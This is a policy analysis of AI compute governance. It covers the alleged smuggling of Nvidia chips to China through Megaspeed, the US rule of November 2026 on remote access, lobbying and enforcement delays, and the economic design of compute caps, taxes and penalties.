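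*The Information*, a technology news site, later made a much larger allegation, that a network linked to Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips into China. Reuters could not verify this. Outlook India puts the value of the diverted chips at $7.5 billion or more, while ChinaTalk gives the same figure for everything Megaspeed reportedly bought. Megaspeed also used some of its chips in its own data centres, so the value of its purchases may overstate the value of the chips diverted.

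The allegations against Megaspeed remain unproven, but the US Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of the company, and Singapore is also investigating. Malaysian police have been looking into the matter since April 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026), but the home minister declined to say whether they had found evidence. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that the Malaysian trade ministry is investigating whether Speedmatrix re-exported chips illegally. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

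On 30 November the Taiwanese company Gigabyte confirmed that a server rack found in Shanghai was one it had originally delivered to a buyer in Malaysia. The rack held 72 restricted Blackwell chips. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had obtained the required export permits and signed agreements that barred resale to restricted destinations. Financing documents linked the rack to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive.

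Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers, which is how a chip registry would work. But the numbers showed only who had received the rack about a year earlier. A registry that required regular proof of location might have revealed the move much sooner. Even that wouldn't settle every case. Nvidia's count exposed a gap of 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, and governments were still investigating the gap a year later.

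### The rule of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, with the Megaspeed affair in the news, BIS issued a rule that extends the controls to rented computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November and, according to BIS (2026), is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. An H100 counts for 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would take 38 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP and just over a year for 10^25. So a Chinese start-up can still rent a modest cluster, but a frontier developer can't rent a large one unless the supplier gets a licence. Several sites count together if their owner has connected them to work as a single pool.

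Suppliers also have to check who owns the data centre's customers. According to National Law Review (2026), the limit covers companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, and subsidiaries anywhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. The limit also applies to access through an intermediary. A chip seller must obtain records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS will presume the seller knew about the prohibited use if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information.

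The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer needs permission for the change. A compute cap would need a similar rule, since operators can easily switch chips between uses.

Other provisions deal with diversion and existing customers:

- **Five countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Buyers with a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates.
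- **Ninety days.** Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future chip supplies.
- **Recommender systems.** The limit doesn't apply to computing power used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, provided that the company files a report with BIS.

The exemption for recommender systems could be large. DayOne runs the two largest sites in Johor and earns 69 percent of its revenue from one global technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the customer is probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Video recommendations are a genuine use, but the same chips can train a language model, and BIS hasn't yet shown how it will check that they are used "exclusively" for recommendations. The rule also doesn't currently stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside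 the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

Parts of the rule may face a legal challenge. BIS now claims that its 2023 restrictions already covered some rented computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that position contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because the agency thought it needed one. The rule applies in the meantime, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

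### How much delay the rule could cause

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as a delay in computing power. If Chinese companies would have had a certain amount by March without the rule but don't reach it until June, the delay is three months. The model counts chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including those rented abroad. In the model, every additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to China's delay by the end of 2028.

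The share of rented computing power that the rule stops depends on what it covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much Chinese companies obtain despite it. Suppose the rule covers 95 percent of rented computing power, BIS approves 30 percent of that, and a quarter of the remainder continues through intermediaries. The rule would then stop 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about half. If the model's relationship holds across the whole range, the delay would be five or six months. Stopping everything would cause a delay of somewhat more than ten months.

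These numbers are plausible for a stock of chips that keeps growing. If China's frontier computing power doubles every year and a third of it disappears, the remaining two-thirds has to grow by half to make up the loss. That takes log 1.5 ÷ log 2 = 0.58 years, or about seven months. If the stock triples every year, it takes a little over four months. ChinaTalk's estimate for a complete cut-off is longer, but it is a projection to the end of 2028, by which time Chinese companies might have rented much more computing power.

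The largest unknown is how much the rule will stop, which accounts for about half the variation in the model's results. BIS will decide each application individually and has published no criteria. It expects about a hundred more applications a year. A generous licensing policy or a loose reading of the recommender exemption would shorten the delay from months to weeks.

ChinaTalk expects China to lag less in AI capability than in chips, because Chinese developers can study American models, train on their outputs or steal them. But even with a copied model, they still need computing power to serve customers. The limit of 758 H100s is low enough to cover large inference clusters, so the rule could slow the growth of Chinese AI services as well as training.

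### What companies did next

Nvidia, the largest supplier, reacted within days and went further than the rule required. It told Dell, Supermicro and its other manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The rule only requires a licence for these countries and exempts many American buyers. In late November, Nvidia's partners didn't know whether the halt was temporary.

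Nvidia has a lot of business in the region. Its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, although that includes some sales to Taiwan and China. But during a shortage Nvidia can probably sell many of the same servers elsewhere. It also had a strong reason to be careful, because a company that large has much more to lose from a scandal than a broker does. The smuggling scandal had taken almost half a trillion dollars off its market value, more than 60 times the $7.5 billion of chips linked to Megaspeed. The sudden resignation of its chief executive contributed to that fall, so the comparison overstates the cost of the smuggling.

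Cloud companies in Southeast Asia are in a worse position, since they can't move a data centre or easily replace Chinese tenants. Aolani, a Singaporean firm, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, which may now drop the deal. Some of Aolani's bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit before any official had refused a licence, because the project might lose its main customer. One cloud executive complained that the 90 days were running out and BIS had given no guidance on how to apply for a licence.

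Some companies changed their plans before the rule existed. In early November, according to ChinaTalk, Oracle dropped a plan to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent, reportedly for five years, because US officials were uneasy about it. The lease would have equaled about 8 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's rented frontier computing power, if each chip counts as one H100. With newer chips, the share would be larger.

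Malaysia has also chosen to cooperate, although Chinese customers paid for much of its data-centre boom. The government told operators with advanced chips to follow the American rule, and by 30 November its trade minister was asking Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. Malaysia's whole data-centre industry depends on American chips, so losing its Chinese customers may be the smaller risk.

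### Whether leakage defeats a restriction

Even with leakage, China has had far less access to AI computing power than the United States. According to Epoch AI, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. If smuggled chips still make up a third of the Chinese total, China would have had roughly 7 percent without them. China's own chipmakers can't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

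Some of that gap would exist without the controls, because Chinese AI companies earn much less than American ones and their government discourages them from buying American chips. But the companies' behaviour suggests the controls hold them back. Buyers who pay a premium of 50 to 100 percent can't get enough chips at the ordinary price. ByteDance and Alibaba together asked for more H200s than smugglers had probably brought into China in two years.

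The controls have been less effective at keeping Chinese models behind. The best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only about four months on Epoch AI's combined index. Better access to chips might have narrowed the gap further, but Chinese developers have followed closely despite a large chip shortage.

A government can tolerate some leakage from a restriction meant to slow a rival. If a quarter of the restricted computing power gets through, blocking the other three-quarters still delays the rival, and the government can add rules as it discovers new routes. The main danger is that it adds them too slowly. After the October 2023 rule, Chinese companies rented chips abroad for about three years before BIS expressly restricted the practice.

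Leakage does far more damage to a cap meant to stop anyone from training a model above a certain size. One percent of Epoch AI's median estimate, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about four and a half days if one developer had them all, but would take more than 12 years to reach 10^27. A high cap could therefore still work despite leaks on the scale of the smuggling into China, as long as no single developer collected a large share of the missing chips. Leaks on that scale would defeat a low cap, so enforcing one would require governments to track chips from the factory much more closely than the United States has tracked its exports.

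## Commercial interests in making and enforcing the rules

Chinese companies rented American chips abroad for about three years before the US government expressly restricted the practice. The government knew about it, since members of Congress had already proposed a law against it. Commercial interests may explain part of the delay. Companies lobby over the wording of a rule before it takes effect. A government may want the growth and tax revenue from the restricted business. Officials who worry about economic consequences can also choose not to enforce an existing rule.

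All of this happened in US chip policy in 2025 and 2026, although diplomacy and rivalry between departments sometimes mattered as much as pressure from industry.

### Two rules that never took hold

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before it left office. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, so that the US government could influence where large amounts of computing power went. That spring the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries.

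The rule nevertheless remained in the regulations for another year and a half. BIS rescinded it in November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's admission in that document that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

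Meanwhile, chips kept arriving in the places the rule was meant to cover, and the data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that probably serve Chinese companies grew quickly. By not enforcing the rule, officials gave up the chance to refuse those chips. They might have licensed some of them anyway, so the lack of enforcement can't explain all of the growth.

The replacement is stricter in one respect. According to WilmerHale, it lets a data centre provide Chinese companies with less than half the computing power that the Diffusion Rule let companies export without a licence as a small order.

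The administration had tried to write a broader replacement earlier in the year. In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft to other agencies for comment. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes its levels:

- Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get fast approval.
- Medium-sized buyers would need permission to apply for a licence, and would have to disclose how they used the chips and admit American inspectors.
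- An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would need its government to negotiate with Washington, and would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

The investment condition resembled earlier deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which reportedly had to match each dollar spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar spent in the United States. A company that wanted capacity only in its own country would have had to raise twice as much capital. Tom's Hardware describes the matching requirement as doubling a buyer's costs, but this overstates the burden because the American spending also buys a data centre that can earn money.

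The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March without explanation. The same article says internal disagreement was the likely cause, while Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* attributes it to pushback from the American AI industry. An official told Reuters only that the proposal had never got past an early stage. Both explanations could be right, since a department that wants more exports can cite industry's objections when arguing with one that wants fewer. The public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

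Either way, the government lost a provision for on-site inspections of foreign data centres, which a compute cap would need. The inspections could have given American officials experience in checking how operators use their chips. The draft also combined this security measure with a demand for investment, which gave foreign buyers another reason to oppose it.

### Lobbying over the text

The clearest example of successful lobbying concerns the Gain AI Act, a bill from the Republican senator Jim Banks that would have given American companies first claim on AI chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led a campaign in 2025, with the White House's support, to remove a version of it from the annual defence bill. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

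Even if Banks is right about the cost, Nvidia had good commercial reasons to pay it. In the three months to October 2026 it took in $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region. At its usual gross margin of about 75 percent, those sales would have produced $1.8 billion of gross profit. A $5 million campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of keeping one such quarter of sales by 0.3 percentage points.

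The White House wanted the same outcome, so that calculation doesn't show that money decided it. Commercial interests also differed. American cloud companies and AI developers were competing for scarce chips and stood to gain from getting them first.

Companies can also argue that a rule is technically impossible. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversion. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)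 reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account calls for some caution, but Nvidia's later actions support it. The company has deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence that helps verify the identity and location of chips. In late November it announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The association's doubts are more reasonable about whether such a system could resist a capable intelligence agency.

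The draft bill would let a chipmaker track chips through inspections, location signals from the chip, or a company's attestation of where its chips are. Attestations are the cheapest for everyone and the easiest to fake. Megaspeed gave a similar assurance in December 2025, when it said that several reviews had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash*. The agencies it cited haven't publicly confirmed this. A tracking law that required only attestations could pass with industry's support but catch few smugglers.

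### The government's share

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would receive 25 percent of the proceeds. The government therefore had a direct financial interest in sales that its officials had to approve.

The government's financial interest could be large relative to Nvidia's. If Nvidia sells $1 billion of H200s at its usual margin, the chips cost $250 million to make. The government takes $250 million of the revenue, which leaves Nvidia with $500 million before tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, the government collects another $105 million. Ignoring research, overheads and any other deductions, the government would end up with $355 million and Nvidia with $395 million.

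Still, $355 million is little for a government that collects over $5 trillion a year. Growth and share prices probably matter more to a president, since AI investment accounts for about a third of recent US growth and Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world. The government can also make a strategic case for the sales. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Nvidia's chief executive told senators that older generations of American technology should be allowed to compete abroad. The controls cover only the most advanced chips, and Trump called selling the others "a good thing" on the day his government released the remote-access rule, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

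Nvidia said in November 2026 that it was no longer selling licensed H200s to China, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. China discourages such purchases, so the approval of these sales may have done less for Nvidia's revenue than supporters or critics expected. But it showed that a president could loosen a major compute restriction without a vote in Congress.

Trump has also treated Nvidia's leadership as a national concern. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over personal relationships, including one with a former Megaspeed executive, and returned on 23 November after Trump called for his reinstatement (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). On 3 December, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

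A government enforcing a compute cap would face the same conflict on a larger scale. If it taxed AI companies heavily or owned shares in them, each chip it kept out of use would cost it money. A fixed licence fee would create less conflict than a percentage of sales, because the government wouldn't earn more from bigger orders.

### Slow enforcement

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Companies on the list need a licence to obtain American exports. Officials at the White House and in the intelligence agencies had reportedly pressed for action since autumn 2025. By the time it was listed, Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

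Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department. He said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had all supported the listing for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). People familiar with the discussions said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted because he feared that trade tensions with China would escalate. Commerce has denied a reported confrontation between the two men over Megaspeed.

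Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's inquiry, but a person familiar with the inquiry told Associated Press that the company didn't intervene. Trade is a better supported explanation for the delay. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025. The department had held off on listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT, while the administration tried to avoid trouble with Beijing. Pressure from Nvidia alone is unlikely to explain a freeze that also protected CXMT.

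Commercial interests were still involved, because a trade conflict with China could hurt many American exporters and importers at once. This is a problem for any compute restriction that depends on one country punishing companies in another. Officials have a reason to delay enforcement if it puts a larger trade relationship at risk, even when the companies they would punish have no influence over them.

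Critics also thought the eventual listing was too weak. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that Commerce had left out a designation that extends the blacklist to foreign-made goods, including most Nvidia chips, which come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the gap mainly affects weaker chips.

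The split between departments also shaped the remote-access rule of November 2026. BIS, which is part of Commerce, issued the rule but announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called this distancing unprecedented and saw it as a possible breakdown in cooperation on export controls, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*.

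The Nvidia scandal helped the rule's supporters, but the idea was older. Reports of a rule on remote access had appeared months earlier, after the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using servers in Thailand to train its Kimi K3 model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that Commerce had considered regulating rented computing power as early as the mid-2000s, but its lawyers concluded it had no authority to. He thinks the scandal made several agencies more willing to act.

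An agency that didn't claim to have written the rule must now decide who gets a licence under it. Its officials can weaken the rule without changing its text, by approving most applications or investigating few violations. Fedasiuk expects the outcome to depend on enforcement, and the Megaspeed case gives little reason to think enforcement will be quick.

### What the scandal and the elections changed

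By early December, Nvidia had lost much of its influence over Congress. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified before the committee.

| Bill | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Chipmakers track the location of advanced chips | In the defence package |
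| AI Overwatch Act | Congress reviews changes to chip export rules | In the defence package |
| Match Act | The US presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | In the defence package |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce gains clear authority over rented computing power | Not among the three approved bills |

Eastland notes that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues that Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He gave that estimate before the final approval became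 public, so the odds are probably better now.

The AI Overwatch Act could matter most for how long restrictions last. The Commerce Department can currently tighten or loosen chip controls without congressional approval, which made the H200 decision possible. Congressional review under the act would make it harder for a later administration to relax the rules under commercial pressure. But companies can lobby Congress too, as Nvidia did in 2025.

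The missing bill would have settled the doubts about BIS's authority over rented computing power. Without it, a cloud company that loses Chinese customers still has a plausible case to bring to court.

The November elections should keep up the pressure on Nvidia. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that the Democrat Elizabeth Warren is due to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export-control laws, from January. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker of the House, wants "ironclad" legislation to keep AI technology from China. Several senior Republicans also want tougher controls, so the pressure doesn't depend on one party. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

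But this hostility is directed at sales to China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Warren accuses Huang of raising profits by putting national security at risk and asks why the government let him. A politician can hold that view and still want American companies to build AI as fast as possible. A White House spokesman defended the controls, saying that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators. Support for keeping chips from a rival is therefore weak evidence of support for a cap that also binds OpenAI and Google.

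Nvidia has moved towards accepting some limits on exports to US adversaries, which cost it fairly little during a shortage. But Huang still lobbied for fewer restrictions in his closed interview with House members on 1 December, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang testifies publicly as the scrutiny of Nvidia deepens*.

### When companies want rules and communities refuse them

Some AI companies ask for regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. Companies have also backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with independent checks on AI systems and the people who carry out those checks.

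A company that is worried about the technology may want a binding law because it would fall behind its competitors if it slowed down alone. Companies also have less admirable reasons to support regulation. One national law is cheaper to follow than many state laws, particularly if it overrides them. A company that already tests its models loses little when testing becomes compulsory. And a company can support regulation in general, then fight the provisions that would cost it money.

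The most useful test of a company's support for limits is what it says about a specific limit that would affect its own plans. A developer's support for audits is weak evidence that it would accept a cap on training compute, because audits let it keep buying chips. Anthropic has proposed a compulsory wait before labs use a new model to build the next one. This is stronger evidence, because the wait would slow Anthropic's own research too.

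Local opposition can restrict computing power against the industry's wishes. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. A site with 100,000 H100s uses roughly as much power as 90,000 American homes. People nearby may face higher bills or a less reliable supply, while most of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. Local representatives therefore have an immediate reason to oppose data centres, whereas the benefits of preventing an AI disaster are uncertain and spread across the world.

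Such a pause is also easy to enforce, because a utility knows whom it has connected. But companies can take their chips to another state or country, or generate their own electricity. The chips already running in Texas can keep training models. If the reason for the pause is a shortage of power, that reason disappears once the grid has enough. Local restrictions could therefore slow the construction of new data centres considerably without limiting the size of any training run.

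### Fines and the gains from breaking a rule

Once a rule exists, a company may decide that breaking it is worth the fine. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, close to Anthropic's current run rate, the maximum is about $2 billion.

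If such a company could raise its revenue by 10 percent for a year by training a prohibited model, it would take in an extra $6.5 billion. If it kept 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, as Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic, it would gain about $5.5 billion. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine, it would come out $3.5 billion ahead.

Uncertain detection makes the deterrent weaker. To cancel a gain of $5.5 billion, the fine would have to be:

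| Chance of being caught and fined | Fine needed | Share of $65 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.5 billion | 8.5% |
| 50% | $11 billion | 17% |
| 25% | $22 billion | 34% |

Rapid growth weakens the fine further, because the Commission calculates it from turnover in the previous financial year. If a company's revenue grew fivefold, from $13 billion to $65 billion, the maximum fine would be $390 million, or 0.6 percent of current revenue. American state penalties are smaller still. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year.

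A company that is caught can lose more than the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. If Europe provided a fifth of the company's revenue, a year without European sales would cost it $13 billion, far more than the fine. Lawsuits, lost customers and a fall in the share price would add to that. The most effective penalty for breaking a compute cap might be to take away some of the violator's chips or its permission to buy new ones, since the loss would grow with the value of the computing power.

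But a penalty deters only if companies expect the government to use it. Withdrawing a model that millions of people and many businesses rely on would hurt its users as well as its developer. A regulator might therefore hesitate, much as Commerce did over Megaspeed. Deleting a prohibited new model before anyone depends on it would be easier, which is another reason to detect violations early.

### The White House accord

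On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

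None of these commitments limits how much computing power a company can use, but they could still be useful. An auditor with real access might discover a dangerous model or a false safety claim, and companies would learn to work with outsiders in their offices. Anthropic, which is now publicly traded, would also take a legal risk under securities law if it told investors that it was complying when it wasn't, though a company could avoid that risk by withdrawing openly.

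The government can apply pressure informally, since it awards contracts to AI companies and Nvidia needs its permission for many exports. But the president would have to use that power against companies whose growth he wants to encourage, and the accord does not oblige him to. Because the accord carries no legal penalty, it does little to reduce the temptation to race ahead of a cautious rival.

The accord could delay a binding law if companies persuade Congress that they are already regulating themselves. Its effect on legislation will depend partly on what the auditors are allowed to publish. Published reports of serious failures will give lawmakers evidence for compulsory rules, but if only the companies' boards see the findings, the public will have little way to tell whether the accord has changed anything.

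## Designing limits that businesses have less reason to resist

The White House accord requires little of AI companies, which is partly why they signed it. A binding limit on compute would cost them much more, so they would resist it more strongly. Lawmakers can reduce the cost by not restricting current business, tightening the limit slowly or compensating companies that lose money. These choices also affect how much a company gains by cheating and what inspectors have to monitor.

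| Design | Who pays | Present revenue that survives | Gain from cheating | What inspectors must monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban with services left running | Leading developers and their investors | Nearly all | Everything a better model would earn | What the chips are computing |
| Training cap that rises on a schedule | Leading developers, through slower growth | Nearly all | A head start on the schedule | What the chips are computing |
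| Tax on compute | Developers and their customers | Most | The tax saved | How much computing each company does |
| Tradable permits | Companies that need more permits than they receive | Most, and some companies gain | The price of the missing permits | Computing done and permits held |
| Compensation for stranded investment | Taxpayers | Depends on the limit, but payments replace some losses | Payment for exaggerated losses | Contracts and the value of idle equipment |
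| Supervised compute for member countries | Countries that supply chips and inspectors | Most, at approved sites | Whatever a secret programme would bring | Declared sites and hidden chips |

A training ban that spares existing services protects the $27 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic take in each quarter, at least until weaker rivals catch up. But it makes cheating very profitable, since nobody else can legally sell a better model. It also requires inspectors to distinguish training from running existing models for customers.

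### A cap that rises

A cap that rises on a schedule reduces the gain from cheating, because competitors can legally train an equally large model a year or two later. Chipmakers and lenders can also plan for the growth that the schedule allows.

How much such a cap slows AI depends on algorithms as well as chips. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these trends multiply effective compute, the amount that today's methods would need for the same result, by about 12 a year. The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at that rate whatever the cap.

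| Training cap | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12-fold | 2.8 years |
| Doubles every year | 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| Stays fixed | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Falls by a third every year | 2-fold | 10 years |

A cap that doubles annually gains only about 13 months over a 1,000-fold increase, so a government that wanted capability to grow slowly might have to lower the cap in FLOP.

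Businesses would like a schedule they can rely on for years, but regulators may need to change it often. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would revise their thresholds at least once a year, and cites a recommendation to revise them every couple of months. felipecalerof suggests letting a company use more compute for research if regulators approve its case that it can manage faster progress safely. Safety research would then have a direct commercial payoff, though companies would also press regulators to approve weak cases.

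### Fixing a price or fixing a quantity

A government can make compute more expensive and let companies decide how much to use, or it can set the amount and let the price adjust. The economist Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the two methods give the same result if the government knows all the costs and benefits, but different results if it has to guess.

Suppose developers rent chips for training at $2 an hour. The government wants them to use 80 million hours a year and expects them to do so at $4 an hour. It can charge a tax of $2 an hour, or it can issue tradable permits for 80 million hours. Each $1 increase in price reduces demand by 10 million hours. Demand then turns out to be weak or strong, with equal probability.

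| | Weak demand | Demand the government expected | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours used with a $2 tax | 60 million | 80 million | 100 million |
| Permit price with a cap of 80 million hours | $0 | $2 | $4 |

The tax fixes the price of compute but not the amount used, while the cap does the opposite. How the harm grows as compute increases determines whether it is worse to get the price or the amount wrong.

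If every hour does $2 of harm to other people, the tax works perfectly, because developers pay for the harm and use only the hours that are worth at least their full cost of $4. The cap loses $20 million whether demand is strong or weak, because it blocks 20 million hours worth an average of $1 more than their full cost when demand is strong and allows 20 million hours worth an average of $1 less when demand is weak.

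Now suppose there is no harm up to 90 million hours, but going over that does $1 billion of damage. Under the tax, use passes that threshold when demand is strong, so the expected damage is $500 million a year. The cap prevents this damage. When demand is strong it also blocks 10 million harmless hours, but those are worth only about $35 million more than their rent. If the government knew in advance how strong demand could get, it could set a tax of $3, which would keep use at 90 million hours when demand is strong.

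Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity can be written as

advantage = σ² × (c − h) ÷ 2c²

where c is how quickly the value of an extra hour falls as companies use more hours, h is how quickly the harm from an extra hour rises, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about what the hours are worth to companies. In the example, c is 10 cents per million hours and the error is $2 in either direction, so σ² is 4. With constant harm, h is zero and the tax is better by $20 million, as before. If h is 30 cents, the cap is better by $40 million. The formula assumes fairly smooth curves, and a true threshold favours the cap even more strongly. Weitzman compares such cases to an emergency airlift, in which too few planes would mean disaster and a few too many would merely be unnecessary.

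A good objection to applying this to AI is that nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a billion hours, every extra hour adds the same small chance of disaster. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, each hour adds $1 of expected harm, and the ideal tax is $1 an hour. But if it would cost $1 trillion, the ideal tax is $1,000 an hour on a chip that rents for $2, which is effectively a ban.

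Demand for AI may also be strongest when the danger is greatest. If a new method suddenly makes models much more useful, companies will want more compute, and the resulting models may be more dangerous too. Weitzman finds that such a link strengthens the case for fixing the quantity rather than taxing it, since a tax would let use rise just as the danger increased.

Prices can rise a lot under a cap. In 2015, the European Union began reducing the supply of HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that tracks environmental crime, reports that as the cut approached 37 percent in 2018, prices peaked at 6 to 13 times their 2015 level. Illegal imports had appeared by 2016. A similar rise would take chip rents from $2 an hour to between $12 and $26.

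A government can also use both methods. Weitzman (2018) points out in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a well-designed combination does better than either alone. For AI, felipecalerof proposes a tax that rises with the compute a company uses for research, a hard limit above that, and a separate cap on each training run. The tax would slow ordinary growth, and the caps would guard against sudden dangers.

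### Taxing compute

A tax has some political advantages. Faivre and Cen note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the US Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other laws can need 60 of 100 votes. Governments also have staff who already audit companies and collect money from them. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

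A tax that looks high compared with the price of electricity can add very little to the cost of AI computing. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, cite a proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 chip and its cooling use roughly one kilowatt, so the tax would add about 5 cents, or 2.6 percent, to an hour of use that costs $2.

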